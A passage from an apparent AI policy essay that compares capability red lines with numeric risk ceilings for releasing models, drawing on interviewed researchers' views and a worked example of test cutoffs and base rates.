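Others doubted that a rule could be both crude and accurate. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it corresponds to the danger people worry about. A benchmark score is easy to check, but it may have little to do with AI systems improving themselves out of control. A researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another predicted that AI might reach whatever near-term threshold people set without much happening, and that the threshold would then look "pretty silly". Anthropic's models give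 this prediction some support, since they have outgrown the automated research tasks without coming close to replacing the company's staff.

Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds. But a government that only receives reports still has to decide how to respond to an alarming one, and that is when it will be under the most commercial and political pressure. The main reason to have a red line is to fix the response before then. Red lines also depend on transparency, because outsiders can't enforce a limit on a model they don't know about, and 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research models for internal use.

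### Could a numeric ceiling do the same?

A regulator could make a ceiling on risk as strict as a red line, for example by forbidding any release with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. No benefit would justify a release above the ceiling, and a company could commit to the ceiling before it had a model to sell. Unlike a capability line, a ceiling would also let a regulator add up the risks of many releases and compare the total with a limit.

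The two rules differ most clearly when there is no doubt about what a model can do. Suppose everyone agrees that a model is past the threshold for biological weapons, but its safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 20,000 a year. The ceiling permits its release and the red line forbids it. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the release, which is the best reason to think that a red line is not just a risk tolerance.

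The defender then has to explain why the capability should matter when the risk is that low. A natural answer is that nobody should trust the estimate, because safeguards fail and people steal models. That is a strong reason for a red line today, but it would not be if the estimates became trustworthy. Anyone who still wanted the ban would then have to argue that building such a model is wrong in itself, as many people believe about biological weapons.

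If a capability line comes with a published test and cutoff, outsiders can check it more easily than a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe. They could repeat the test, which they can't yet do for Anthropic's threshold on known chemical and biological weapons. To check a ceiling, they would also have to agree on the base rate and the chance of successful misuse.

A regulator could also avoid estimating the chance of misuse by limiting the probability that a model is past the threshold. If it forbids any release where that probability is above 1%, the cutoff in the running example would be 41.0 at a base rate of 10% and 35.5 at a base rate of 50%. People who disagreed about the base rate would then disagree about the cutoff by less than 6 points, whereas with the ceiling on catastrophe their answers ranged from a cutoff of 31.1 to no test at all. This rule would cause many false alarms. The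 higher cutoff would stop 58% of harmless models at 50, and the lower one would stop 90%.
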